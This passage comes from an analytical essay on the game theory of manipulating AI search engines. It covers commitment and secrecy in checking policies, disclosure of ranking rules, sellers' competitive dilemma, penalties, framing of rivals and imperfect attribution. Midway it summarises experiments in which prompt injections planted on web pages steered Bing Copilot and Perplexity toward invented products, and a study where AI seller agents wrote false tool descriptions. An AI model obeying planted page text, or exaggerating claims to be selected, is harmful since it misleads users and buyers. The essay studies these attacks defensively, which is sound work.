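Real defenders and attackers rarely have exactly opposite interests. Korzhyk and colleagues study a broader class called security games, in which an attacker chooses one target and guarding a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker. They prove that the best odds to publish are also equilibrium odds if any guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover just part of the group. The defender can then use the same odds whether or not attackers are watching. The airport checkpoints meet this condition, but the air marshals don't because they can't cover only the outbound flight of a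 round trip.

When an attacker can hit several targets at once, a defender's best odds of checking each target often depend on whether it publishes them, as Korzhyk and colleagues found in simulations. A content manipulator can post the same text on hundreds of pages, so an operator shouldn't assume that the best odds to publish are also the best odds to keep secret.

### Paying for checks

Guarding costs nothing extra in the reviewer example. When each check costs money, the ability to commit can be worth a lot.

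Suppose the operator loses 1 by running a check and 4 from manipulation that goes unchecked. A check always finds planted text and prevents the damage. Alder gains 2 from planted text that goes unchecked and loses 3 if the operator catches it.

| | Alder plants text | Alder is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Operator checks | Operator loses 1, Alder loses 3 | Operator loses 1, Alder gets 0 |
| Operator doesn't check | Operator loses 4, Alder gains 2 | Both get 0 |

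Without commitment, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If Alder is honest, the operator would rather not spend resources on checking. If the operator doesn't check, Alder plants text. The operator then wants to check, which makes Alder want to be honest again.

The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies. If the operator checks with probability $p$, planting text earns Alder $2(1-p) - 3p = 2 - 5p$ on average, which is zero at $p = 2/5$. If Alder plants text with probability $q$, the operator loses 1 by checking and $4q$ on average by not checking, and these are equal at $q = 1/4$. In equilibrium, the operator checks two fifths of the time, Alder plants text a quarter of the time, and the operator loses 1 on average.

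If the operator commits to checking two fifths of the time, Alder gets 0 on average whether it manipulates or stays honest. If Alder breaks the tie in the operator's favor and stays honest, the operator's only cost is 0.4 for the checks. The operator checks as often as it did in the equilibrium, but Alder no longer manipulates. In the equilibrium, Alder had to cheat sometimes because the operator would otherwise have stopped checking. A binding commitment keeps the operator checking even when Alder never cheats.

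The tie makes the policy fragile, because the operator loses $0.4 + 0.6 \times 4 = 2.8$ if Alder plants text anyway. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that this fragility is typical. If the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from any continuous distribution, then with probability one the best commitment is either a fixed action or a mixed strategy that small deviations in the follower's response can undermine.

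The operator can protect itself with little loss by checking a little more often. At 41%, Alder loses 0.05 on average by planting text, and the operator loses 0.41 from checking. A wider margin also protects against errors about Alder's payoffs. If unchecked text is actually worth 3 to Alder, checking 41% of pages doesn't deter it, and the operator loses 2.77. Checking 51% deters Alder in both cases, and the operator loses only 0.51. The operator must estimate what manipulation is worth to manipulators, who may feign different preferences to mislead it.

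### A promise the operator would like to break

Once Alder believes the announcement and stays honest, every check wastes money, and the operator could save 0.4 by quietly stopping. If Alder expects that, it goes back to manipulating, and the announcement achieves nothing. Conitzer makes the same point about a leader who merely states a plan. The operator has to be bound to its announcement, for example by an outside auditor who counts the checks or by a reputation it would lose.

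Reputation works less well if manipulators see only a few of the operator's past actions. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) studies followers who must estimate the leader's odds from a limited number of observations. This noise slightly helps the leader in some games, but in others it eliminates the advantage of commitment, and the odds that would be best under perfect observation are a poor choice.

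In the inspection example, suppose Alder sees ten randomly chosen past cases and assumes that the operator checks all pages at the same rate as in that sample. If the operator actually checks 41% of pages, Alder will see three checks or fewer about 36% of the time and conclude that manipulation pays. The operator's average loss is then about 1.25, more than the 1 it loses without any commitment. If it checks 60% of pages, Alder draws the wrong conclusion only about 5% of the time, and the loss falls to about 0.69. An operator that relies on its track record should therefore check more often than is optimal in the simple model, or publish the record so that manipulators don't have to guess.

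Many real policies, including Google's, are too vague to count as commitments to odds. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* studies a weaker form of commitment, in which a leader can only promise to choose from a certain set of actions. If the available sets are intervals that don't overlap and together cover all the options, the leader's payoff lies between what it would get with no commitment and with full commitment. With other sets, the leader can do worse than with no commitment.

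### When honest publishers have to guess

Alder is an opponent in all these examples. But the magazine that tests grinders also reads the operator's policy, and the operator wants the magazine's pages to pass. If the magazine misunderstands what the engine rewards, the operator loses a good source.

In the earlier scoring example, a public threshold of 0.75 let through exactly the pages with true scores above 0.5, because publishers were willing to raise a page's score by up to 0.25. If the operator hides this threshold and publishers believe it is 0.70, the publisher of a good page with a true score of 0.6 raises it only to 0.70, and the page fails. A page at 0.72 also fails, because its publisher thinks it is safe and leaves it alone. Every page with a true score between 0.5 and 0.75 fails in one of these two ways. If true scores are spread evenly, that is a quarter of all pages and half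 of the good ones, even though the publishers' guess was off by only 0.05.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the damage the price of opacity. If the operator uses the rule $f$ and people believe the rule is $\hat f$, the price is

$$\text{err}(f, \hat f) - \text{err}(f, f),$$

where the first term is the share of people the operator misclassifies when they respond to $\hat f$, and the second is the share it misclassifies when they know $f$. In the example the price is 25 percentage points.

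The paper proves that keeping a rule secret causes more errors than publishing it whenever secrecy changes the results of more than twice as many people as the public rule would misclassify. Secrecy can correct a result only where the public rule would have made a mistake, so the corrections can't outnumber those mistakes, and every other changed result is a new mistake. The paper also proves that everyone whose result changes would have passed under the public rule but fails when the same rule is kept secret.

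Secrecy therefore helps if the people it excludes didn't deserve to pass. The threshold example shows how much this depends on the rule. The table gives the share of all pages that the engine misclassifies.

| What publishers believe | True threshold 0.5 | True threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| The exact threshold | 25%, bad pages that pass | 0% |
| A threshold 0.05 too low | 0% | 25%, good pages that fail |
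| A threshold 0.05 too high | 20%, bad pages that pass | 5%, good pages that fail |
| Nothing, so they change nothing | 0% | 25%, good pages that fail |

At a threshold of 0.5, good pages pass without help, so only manipulators need to know the threshold, and secrecy works well until they learn it. At 0.75, good publishers need to know it too. A defender does worst when it toughens a rule because people might game it, then hides the rule from the honest people who have to meet it.

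Ghalme and colleagues study operators that keep their decision rule secret. In one simulation, where each person learned the rule from a limited number of examples, secrecy raised the operator's error rate by about 50 percentage points when people had very few examples. This increase, which the paper calls the "price of opacity", leveled off at about 30 points once people had seen around 100 examples, even though their estimate of the rule was nearly right by then.

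Another experiment used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a lending website, with simulated applicants. The loss from secrecy was about 9 points when applicants had seen few examples and still about 4 points after they had seen 4,096. With few examples, the secret rule rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have accepted if they had known the rule. Applicants with few contacts on Prosper's social network had less to learn from. One simulated applicant would have qualified without changing her application, but nearly all of her contacts had been rejected, so she changed it and was rejected too.

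These losses arise partly because the operator doesn't know what people believe about its rule. It designs the rule for people who know it, then hides it from them. Ghalme and colleagues show that an operator that knew these beliefs exactly could account for them and learn a suitable rule, but they consider such knowledge unrealistic. The price of opacity can also be negative, as in the left column of the table.

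### Showing people the draw

In the reviewer example, leaking the draw doubled the operator's loss. In 2023, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang found a setting in which revealing the draw helps (*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, 2024).

An adversary sends applicants one at a time, in the worst order for the operator, which draws its rule at random in each round. The adversary knows the odds but must pick the next applicant before the draw. The applicant may then make certain changes to pass, seeing only the odds beforehand in one version of the game and the drawn rule in the other.

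The operator's regret is how many more mistakes it makes than the best fixed rule would have made if applicants had known that rule and responded to it. If applicants see only the odds of each rule being drawn, regret can grow in proportion to the number of applicants, so the extra error rate may not fall as more people apply. If they see the drawn rule, and the adversary fixes the order of applicants in advance, regret grows at most like $T^{2/3}$, where $T$ is the number of applicants. Ignoring constants, that limits the extra mistakes to about 100 among 1,000 applicants (10%) and 10,000 among a million (1%).

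A qualified applicant who sees the drawn rule can make whatever change it requires, while one who sees only the odds may make a change that the drawn rule doesn't reward. Ahmadi and colleagues describe the operator and the applicants as cooperating against the adversary who chooses the order. Unqualified applicants can use the information too, but they could also have gamed the fixed rule that serves as the benchmark. So the result doesn't mean that revealing the draw stops manipulation.

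Hiding the draw makes sense when the people who would use it want the operator to fail, such as a manipulator looking for an unguarded page. Qualified applicants want the operator to classify them correctly, and the operator gains when they know how to pass. Most search engines face both groups and can't easily inform one without informing the other.

### Publishers who go by last year's rule

Hiding a rule causes more trouble if the operator keeps changing it. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025), people can't see the current rule but know the earlier ones, much as university applicants may know previous years' cutoff scores. They respond to a weighted average of the earlier rules, in which each rule counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one after it. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a rule from two rounds ago counts 90% as much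 as last round's.

Suppose the engine used to reward long lists of specifications but now rewards original test photographs, and the magazine has time for only one of them. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a long history, the new rule outweighs the old one only after seven rounds in force. Until then, the magazine keeps writing specifications and the engine keeps rejecting a good page. If the operator had announced the change, the magazine would have switched at once.

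Shao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the operator's mistakes by a factor of about $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 in this example. In other cases, the factor is the largest number of different original pages that could turn into the same page. This second factor arises because publishers who don't know the rule may change their pages for nothing, and the operator then can't tell what the originals looked like. When the rule is public, a publisher who can't pass has no reason to change anything, so the operator sees the original page.

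A cautious operator can limit its mistakes by accepting anything that at least one still-plausible rule would accept. It then makes roughly no more mistakes than the number of rules it is considering, however long people's memories are. But Shao and colleagues found a case with only two possible rules in which the mistakes never stop if people use common learning methods that sometimes try the second-best option.

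The proofs assume that the operator doesn't randomize and that some rule would classify everyone correctly if people knew it. They concern the worst possible sequence of applicants, so an ordinary search engine might lose much less by hiding a change. The effect of randomized rules is still an open problem.

### Announcing several possible rules

An operator can also disclose part of its policy. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), the operator publishes a set of possible rules without revealing which one is real. People are cautious, so they make a change only if it will satisfy every rule in the set and is worth the effort or expense.

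For example, a search engine could announce that it will judge grinder pages on either their measurements or their repair advice, without saying which. Passing is worth 1 to Alder, and faking either kind of content takes 0.6 worth of work. If Alder knew which kind counted, it would fake only that one. Faking both takes 1.2, which is more than passing is worth, so Alder gives up. The magazine already has real measurements and needs only 0.3 worth of work to add repair advice, so it does the work and passes.

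Hikri and Rosenfeld tested the idea on artificial data that no single linear rule could classify perfectly. A rule that ignored gaming classified 62.9% of cases correctly. The best fully public rule their method found reached 88.4%, a set of two possible rules reached 94.5%, and a set of three reached 99.2%. Each rule draws a straight boundary, but the region where cases satisfy several rules at once can have corners, which fitted these data better.

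More ambiguity isn't always better. In a second test, the burden on people who deserved to pass fell as the set grew, then rose. In a third, with census data and simulated behavior, the method stopped adding ambiguity well before it reached the permitted limit. When a rule was trained for full disclosure and made ambiguous afterwards, its accuracy quickly fell to 50%, no better than chance, as the ambiguity grew. As with a secret threshold, the result depends on whether the people who give up are mostly the ones who should have failed.

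Hiding only the threshold has a more limited effect, because cautious people aim for the strictest possibility, but it can still be useful. If the engine in the scoring example announces a threshold somewhere between 0.5 and 0.75 and actually uses 0.5, a cautious manipulator below 0.5 doesn't try to pass, because they can't afford to reach 0.75. Good pages, such as a small coffee forum that would have failed at 0.75, pass even if their owners can't afford any boost. However, some good publishers will still pay for a boost they didn't need.

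All of this depends on people being cautious. Hikri and Rosenfeld say that their approach suits people who will put in extra effort to guarantee a pass rather than gamble. That may describe someone preparing for a job interview, but a spammer with a thousand pages can tolerate most of them failing. If Alder thinks the thresholds 0.5 and 0.75 are equally likely, raising a page from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers its payoff by 0.4 but gives it an even chance of gaining 1, which is a good bet. It can also post several versions and see which ones pass.

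An operator can also publish a vague policy. *Commitments with Ambiguity* (2024) studies leaders who commit to a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. In the inspection example, an operator could promise to check between 30% and 50% of pages. Alder stays honest if it assumes the rate is 50%, even when the true rate is 30%, but it plants text if it assumes the rate is 30%.

### What Google withholds

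In April 2012 Google announced a ranking change to combat web spam that would noticeably affect about 3.1% of English queries. The announcement, *Another step to reward high-quality sites*, showed examples of sites that would lose rank and told site owners to make good sites for their visitors. But it didn't name the signals the new algorithm used, because Google didn't want "to give people a way to game our search results".

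The commitment theorem doesn't refute this argument. The inspection example assumed that a check always finds planted text, whatever Alder knows. If Alder learns from the published signals how to disguise its text, a check finds it only with some probability $d$. Planting text then earns Alder $2 - 5pd$ on average, so deterring it takes a checking rate of at least $0.4/d$. If disclosure cuts $d$ from 1 to 0.5, the operator has to check 80% of pages instead of 40%, and its costs double. If $d$ falls below 0.4, even checking every page won't deter Alder.

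The same calculation gives Google a reason to say more about its checks than it does now. Publishing how often it checks and what happens to sites that break the rules would help deter spammers if they currently underestimate the risk and Google keeps to what it publishes. These details wouldn't teach anyone how to disguise planted text.

Keeping the signals secret also works only until outsiders learn them from the engine's decisions, as Hardt and colleagues warned. Spammers have more time and money to probe the engine than the owner of a coffee forum does, so a badly kept secret can hide the rule mainly from honest publishers. The case for secrecy is strongest for signals that are easy to fake, such as a sober tone. If a signal is hard to fake, such as months of original test data, publishing it hardly lowers $d$, and the magazine no longer has to guess what the engine rewards.

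## How competition drives manipulation and what a penalty changes

In the examples so far, usually only Alder manipulated. But Birch can plant text too, and then each seller's best choice depends on what the other does. Competition can lead both to manipulate even though both would earn more if neither did.

### Why both sellers plant text

In the earlier market of 100 shoppers a day, a seller who manipulates alone outsells its rival 70 to 30 and spends the equivalent of 2 sales on the planted text. Suppose that when both sellers plant text, the answer gets so bad that 10 shoppers give up on it, and the sellers split the other 90. The table shows what each seller earns after costs, with Alder's earnings first.

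| | Birch is honest | Birch plants text |
|---|---|---|
| Alder is honest | 50, 50 | 30, 68 |
| Alder plants text | 68, 30 | 43, 43 |

If Birch abstains from planting text, Alder earns 68 by planting it and 50 by abstaining. If Birch plants text, Alder earns 43 by doing the same and 30 by abstaining. Planting text is therefore Alder's best response either way, and the same is true for Birch. Both end up planting text and earning 43 each, although they would earn 50 each if both abstained.

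Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to abstain wouldn't help on its own, because either seller could earn 18 more by breaking it. The dilemma would remain even if all 100 shoppers stayed, because both sellers would pay for text whose effects cancel out and earn only 48 each.

### What happened when several sellers attacked at once

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) looked for this dilemma in commercial systems. They put 50 web pages about invented cameras, books and news on their own site, added prompt injections to some, and asked two AI search engines, Bing Copilot and Perplexity, for recommendations.

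In one test, Bing chose among invented cameras and real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. A prompt injection raised the rate at which Bing recommended the invented camera from 34.0% to 59.4%, while the rate for the real cameras stayed at 57.9%. The injection did hurt a rival when all the cameras were invented. Before the attack, Bing always recommended both cameras, but afterwards it was 2.5 times as likely to recommend the attacker's camera as the rival's.

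The researchers then let four products compete and added injections one page at a time. The table shows the change in a seller's recommendation rate, in percentage points, when that seller joined the attackers.

| Seller that joins | Bing Copilot | Perplexity with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −5 |
| Second | +32 | +17 |
| Third | +28 | −7 |
| Fourth | −16 | −99 |

Every seller did worse when all four attacked than when none attacked. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything when there were several attacks, which explains the 99-point loss.

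This only loosely fits the prisoner's dilemma that Nestaas and colleagues call it. In a strict dilemma, each seller does better by attacking whatever the others do, but here the fourth seller would have done better to stay out, at least if it cared only about how often the engine recommended it. The first attacker on Bing may still have profited even though its own recommendation rate didn't change, because an engine that recommends Alder alone probably sends it more buyers than one that recommends Alder and three rivals.

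These scores describe systems from around early 2024. Microsoft added protections to Bing after the researchers reported the attacks that March, and the researchers don't expect anyone to reproduce the exact results. Their queries also told the engines to look at the researchers' site, so the tests measure the effect of planted text once an engine reads it, but not how hard it is to get an engine to read it.

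### Later tests with more sellers

No later study repeats this experiment on current search engines, but several test related kinds of competition. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary rewriting without injections on more than 1,900 queries about products, news and other subjects. Most methods barely moved a page up the list of citations even when only one page used them, and the gains shrank as more pages used them.

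*Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how much of an answer draws on each page, and found that rewriting helps. With five pages per query, a page got about 20% of the answer when nobody rewrote anything. The share of a page that was not rewritten fell to 18% on average across tests in which zero to four rivals had rewritten theirs. When all four had, even a page that used one of the simple rewriting methods got less than its original share. The shares add up to 100%, so the rivals with stronger methods took what it lost. A seller in such a market therefore has to keep rewriting to hold its position.

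Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of current models in *Toolflation*. They built markets from real data-collection tools, with ten competing to supply Amazon data and ten to supply Instagram data. An AI agent acting as the seller wrote each tool's description, and other agents chose tools from the descriptions alone. The researchers told the sellers to get selected more often and didn't mention honesty. They had already run every tool on every task, so they knew which claims were true.

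All five models tested as sellers came to write descriptions claiming data that the tools mostly didn't return. Four models' descriptions stayed fairly restrained, and their buyers succeeded about as often as before. The fifth model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, listed data missing from its own sample output and copied the wording of popular rivals. Buyers could no longer tell the tools apart and mostly took whichever came first. On Amazon tasks, their success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, barely better than choosing at random.

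False claims could be profitable in these markets, and nobody punished them. The four restrained models therefore passed up some of the gains available in the dilemma. Adding one sentence that asked for accurate claims also restrained Gemini, but a seller that profits from exaggeration has little reason to add it.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose the operator penalizes planted text, so that a seller that plants it loses $E$ sales on average. If Birch is honest, Alder makes $68 - E$ sales by planting text and 50 by abstaining, so it abstains once $E$ exceeds 18. If Birch plants text, Alder makes $43 - E$ sales by planting text and 30 by abstaining, so it abstains once $E$ exceeds 13.

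| Expected penalty | What the sellers do |
|---|---|
| Less than 13 | Both plant text |
| Between 13 and 18 | One plants text and the other abstains, or both choose at random |
| More than 18 | Both abstain |

A penalty too small to deter the sellers leaves them worse off than no penalty. With a penalty of 10, both still plant text, and each earns 33 instead of 43. With a penalty in the middle range, a seller gains from planting text only if its rival doesn't, much as the fourth attacker on Bing lost by joining the other three.

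The expected penalty depends on how often the operator catches planted text. In the earlier example, a penalty cut Alder's sales from 70 to 20, a loss of 50, so catching 36% of planted text is enough to make the expected loss 18 sales. Discounting removes only the 20 extra sales, so the operator would have to catch 90% for the same expected loss. The main argument for penalties is that they can deter manipulation even when the detector misses most of it. The calculation does not include the sales Birch gains when Alder is penalized, which give Birch a reason to frame Alder.

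An operator can also reward honesty by ranking honest pages higher. If this cuts the lone manipulator's earnings from 68 to 60, the necessary penalty falls from 18 to 10. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) tested a scheme of this kind in simulations where sellers rewrote their pages over five rounds. The platform penalized suspicious rewrites but rewarded those that made facts already on the original page easier to find.

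In their main shopping test, a defense that removed suspicious pages left sellers with 51% less exposure than they had before any manipulation. With the reward scheme, exposure ended 2% above that level. Xu and colleagues favor the scheme because it has the highest total when they add the visibility a defense takes back from manipulation to the change in sellers' exposure. However, that total is positive whenever rewriting alone raises visibility, whatever the defense does. Their direct ratings of answer quality are better evidence, and those improved only slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers averaged 0.520 with the scheme and 0.506 to 0.515 with the other defenses.

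### When sellers meet again

Alder and Birch compete every day, so Birch can respond tomorrow to what Alder does today. In *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, Hu (2025) asks when fear of retaliation is enough to keep two sellers honest.

In each period, both sellers decide at the same time whether to attack, which here means manipulating the ranking. An attack costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$. If one seller's attack succeeds and the other's doesn't, the successful seller takes the whole market, which is worth 1. If both succeed, they split a market that has shrunk to a fraction $\beta$ of its value, because the answers have become less useful. Otherwise they share the market equally. This gives a seller the following average payoffs:

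- If both abstain, it earns $\tfrac{1}{2}$.
- If it attacks alone, it earns $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{p}{2} - c$.
- If it abstains while the other attacks, it earns $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{p}{2}$.
- If both attack, it earns $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{(1-\beta)p^2}{2} - c$.

The discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, measures patience. If it is 0.9, a sale in the next period is worth 90% of a sale now. Hu first assumes that both sellers follow a "grim trigger" strategy, meaning they abstain until someone attacks and then attack forever.

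A seller that breaks the peace gains $\tfrac{p}{2} - c$ in the first period. In every later period it earns $\tfrac{(1-\beta)p^2}{2} + c$ less than it would have under peace. Adding up the later periods at their discounted value multiplies that loss by $\tfrac{\delta}{1-\delta}$. Peace lasts if the gain is no larger than the loss:

$$\frac{p}{2} - c \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\left(\frac{(1-\beta)p^2}{2} + c\right), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta \;\ge\; \frac{p-2c}{p+(1-\beta)p^2}.$$

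Patient sellers and expensive attacks therefore make peace easier to keep.

### Why weaker attacks can be more tempting

A defense that lowers $p$ has opposing effects, since it reduces the gain from attacking but also weakens retaliation. The gain and the loss from retaliation don't shrink at the same rate. Halving $p$ halves the term $\tfrac{p}{2}$ in the gain. It cuts the part of the loss that comes from both attacks succeeding to a quarter, because that happens with probability $p^2$.

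Suppose the market is worth 100 sales per period, an attack costs 5, the market keeps 20% of its value if both attacks succeed, and $\delta$ is 0.55.

| Chance that an attack succeeds | Gain in the first period | Later losses, at today's value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45 | 55 | Abstain |
| 50% | 20 | 18 | Attack |
| 20% | 5 | 8 | Abstain |

Competitors in this market would start attacking if a defense blocked half of all attacks, but they would stop again if it blocked four fifths, because an attack would then hardly be worth making.

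This result depends on several assumptions. The sellers punish each other by manipulating, so a defense against manipulation also weakens the punishment. The punishment lasts forever, and successful attacks on both sides shrink the market. If the market didn't shrink ($\beta = 1$) and attacks had a fixed cost, lowering $p$ would always make peace easier. It would also do so if sellers played tit-for-tat, retaliating once and then forgiving. Peace would then require $\delta \ge 1 - \tfrac{2c}{p}$, and this threshold falls as $p$ falls.

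Hu also considers attacks that cost less when they succeed less often. This assumption makes sense when a seller chooses a cruder attack, but less sense when a defense lowers the success rate, because blocking half of Alder's attempts doesn't reduce the cost of writing them.

Some defenses cap the success rate of attacks. Hu argues that lowering the cap from 100% to 60% achieves nothing if sellers can choose any rate up to the cap, because attacking is most tempting at about 51% in the example, and a seller would have picked that rate anyway. But this assumes that the rival retaliates at the same strength. With a fixed cost per attack, a stronger attack always earns more in Hu's payoffs, whatever the rival does, so sellers who chose separately would both go up to the cap.

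The basic paradox gets stronger when attacks cost almost nothing. At $c = 0$, the condition for peace becomes $\delta \ge \tfrac{1}{1+(1-\beta)p}$, so any reduction in the success rate $p$ makes peace harder to keep. With $\beta$ still at 0.2, the threshold for $\delta$ rises from 0.56 when attacks always succeed to 0.93 when they succeed a tenth of the time. Hu roughly estimates that an attack costs between 0.015% and 45% of what a seller earns from the relevant searches in one period, so near-zero costs are realistic for valuable searches.

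However, more attacks don't necessarily mean more harm. If both sellers attack and each succeeds 10% of the time, both succeed in only 1% of periods. An operator that judged its defense by the number of attempted attacks could abandon a defense that was protecting shoppers well.

### Many sellers and cheap entry

Hu's model describes two established sellers who watch each other closely. Most markets on the web have many more sellers, and the threat of retaliation weakens as their number grows. With ten equal sellers, each has only a tenth of the market to lose, while a successful lone attacker still takes all of it. Suppose that attacks succeed 80% of the time and cost 5% of the market, and that retaliation would cut the attacker's earnings to zero forever. Two sellers can then refrain from attacking each other if $\delta$ is at least 0.41. Ten sellers need a $\delta$ of at least 0.87, and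 fifty need at least 0.97.

Hu concludes, more hopefully, that peace gets easier to sustain as the number of attackers grows. But the formulas behind this conclusion count a seller as one of the successful attackers even when its own attack has failed. With two sellers, the formulas don't give the same payoffs as the basic model, so the conclusion isn't reliable.

When sellers differ, whether they all keep refraining from manipulation depends on the seller most tempted to start. Hu shows that this is the seller with the cheapest or most effective attacks, or the least patience. If anyone can open a shop, there will often be a newcomer who plans to sell for a month and disappear, and who therefore isn't deterred by the threat of retaliation.

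Retaliation also requires sellers to know who attacked. Hu assumes that sellers see each other's actions after every period, and acknowledges that this is the best case for cooperation. Real sellers see rankings and citations, which also change for reasons other than manipulation. Manipulators can also hide the source of an attack. When Nestaas and colleagues put an injection on a page unrelated to the news outlet it promoted, Bing didn't mention that page in 80% of the successful attacks.

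Fear of retaliation could therefore plausibly keep sellers from manipulating content in a market with a few well-known brands, but is unlikely to do so in an open one. Neither the experiments nor the model establishes how common such restraint is. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* similarly notes that the tests with several attackers show interference between pages but don't establish an equilibrium on the real web. Fear of retaliation also probably doesn't explain why four of the models that Tang and colleagues tested held back, since those agents started each round with no memory of the last.

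The penalty needed to deter attacks depends heavily on the kind of market. In the example where attacks succeed half the time, two patient sellers are close to refraining from attacks without a penalty, and an expected penalty of 0.75 sales per attack is enough to deter them. A seller who will be gone next period ignores retaliation, so the penalty has to cancel the whole gain of 20 sales.

That seller may also be able to escape the penalty by abandoning its site. If a new site costs as much as 10 sales bring in, no penalty on the old site can cost the seller more than that, even if the operator always catches the seller afterwards. The penalty then deters the seller only if the operator also blocks enough attacks to cut their success rate to 30%, where the gain is no more than the price of a new site.

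## Planting manipulation to get a rival penalized

When a penalty takes sales from Alder, some of those sales go to Birch. Birch can exploit this by framing Alder, which means planting manipulative text that appears to serve Alder so that the search engine punishes Alder. Unlike most content manipulators, a framer wants the detector to catch the text, and so has every reason to make it blatant, with absurd superlatives or a clumsily hidden command.

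### When framing pays

An invented example shows how the size of the penalty affects both kinds of manipulation. Successful manipulation is worth 10 to the seller it favors, and placing the text costs 0.5. The detector catches ordinary manipulative text half the time, and the operator then imposes a penalty that costs the favored seller $P$. A seller that promotes itself earns on average

$$0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 - 0.5P = 4.5 - 0.5P,$$

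so deterring it takes a penalty of at least 9.

Suppose Birch instead plants blatant text that praises Alder. The detector catches such text 95% of the time. In 80% of those cases, the operator wrongly attributes the text to Alder and applies a penalty. In the other 20%, the operator suspects a setup and only discounts the text. Birch captures 30% of whatever Alder loses and bears 30% of whatever Alder gains, and other sellers account for the rest.

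Alder therefore gets the penalty 76% of the time, and Birch gains $0.3P$ each time, or $0.228P$ on average. In the other direction, the detector misses the text 5% of the time, and the text then works as an advertisement for Alder. Alder gains 10 and Birch loses 3, which reduces Birch's average payoff by 0.15. Placing the text reduces it by another 0.5. Framing Alder therefore has an expected payoff of $0.228P - 0.65$ for Birch, which is positive once $P$ exceeds about 2.85.

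| Penalty | Payoff from promoting oneself | Payoff from framing a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (discounting) | 4.50 | −0.65 |
| 2 | 3.50 | −0.19 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.00 | 1.40 |
| 20 | −5.50 | 3.91 |

No penalty makes both unprofitable. Between 2.85 and 9 a seller can profit from either, and above about 7 framing is the better business.

Discounting removes the motive for framing a rival, since Birch would be paying to place text that can only help Alder. But self-promotion still has a payoff of 4.5, which would fall to zero only if the AI caught 95% of ordinary manipulation.

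The operator could also try to make fewer attribution errors. At a penalty of 9, framing is no longer profitable if the operator blames the framed seller in at most about 25% of the cases it detects. Blaming sellers less often isn't enough by itself, because guilty sellers will also claim they were framed. If the operator believes half of these false claims, the penalty has to double to 18 to deter self-promotion, and the tolerable error rate falls to about 13%. To deter both self-promotion and framing, the operator must penalize sellers that planted the detected text about four times as often as sellers that were framed.

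Better detection of ordinary manipulation also solves the problem. If the detector catches 75% of it, a penalty of 2.7 deters self-promotion and is just low enough to keep framing unprofitable, even with the original attribution error.

Framing is also less profitable when there are more sellers. If Alder and Birch are the only ones, Birch captures everything Alder loses, and framing is profitable once the penalty exceeds about 1.3. If fifty equal sellers share the market, Birch captures only about 2% of Alder's loss, and the penalty would have to exceed about 34. An operator could then impose the penalty of 9 without making framing profitable. Framing is mainly a danger in markets with few sellers, or wherever the second-ranked product can expect to take over the first one's sales.

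### Fitting the penalty to the text

The example assumes the same penalty for everything the detector catches. That is what makes blatant text such a good weapon, since it brings the full penalty with near certainty. The operator could instead choose penalties so that planted text, on average, neither helps nor hurts the seller it favors. If the detector catches a certain kind of text with probability $d$, the favored seller gains $10(1-d)$ on average from the copies that get through and loses $dP$ from the ones that don't. These cancel when

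$$P = \frac{10(1-d)}{d}.$$

The penalty is 10 for text that the detector catches half the time and about 0.53 for text that it catches 95% of the time. A seller that promotes itself with either kind loses just the 0.5 it spent. Birch loses 0.53 by framing Alder with blatant text and 0.80 by framing Alder with ordinary text.

The most obvious violations need only the lightest penalties. A seller gains hardly anything from text that the detector nearly always catches, so there is little to deter.

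The rule would be hard to apply because an operator needs to know how often its detector misses each kind of text. It can test the detector on its own samples, but it can't count what it has missed. Birch can also plant subtle text and then report it. If the report makes detection certain, a penalty of 10 earns Birch $0.8 \times 0.3 \times 10 - 0.5 = 1.9$. An operator that accepts reports from the public, as Google does, would have to discount reported text without adding a penalty.

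### Punishing when the culprit is uncertain

Governments face a similar problem after a cyberattack, when they want to retaliate but aren't sure against whom. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models one defender and $n$ potential attackers. With probability $\gamma$, one randomly chosen attacker gets an opportunity to attack. Attacking is worth $x_i$ to attacker $i$, who alone knows this value, and being punished lowers any attacker's payoff by 1.

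The defender sees a signal $s$, such as the location of a server or the style of some code, but not who attacked. The signal appears with probability $\pi_i^s$ if attacker $i$ attacked and $\pi_0^s$ if nobody did. One possible signal is that nothing looks unusual. The defender can make three kinds of mistake in this model: raising a false alarm, missing an attack, or detecting an attack but blaming the wrong party.

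If each attacker $j$ uses its opportunities with probability $p_j$, the defender's belief that $i$ is guilty after signal $s$ follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\beta_i^s = \frac{\gamma p_i \pi_i^s}{n\pi_0^s + \gamma \sum_j p_j\,(\pi_j^s - \pi_0^s)}.$$

The numerator measures how often $i$ attacks and produces this signal, and the denominator measures how often the signal appears for any reason. The same trace is therefore more incriminating for a party that attacks often.

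Punishing a guilty attacker is worth $y_i$ to the defender, an amount between 0 and 1, and punishing an innocent one is worth $y_i - 1$, which is a loss. The defender therefore punishes $i$ when its belief exceeds a cutoff of $1 - y_i$. Attackers use a cutoff as well. If $r_i^s$ is the probability that the defender punishes $i$ after signal $s$, attacking raises $i$'s risk of punishment by

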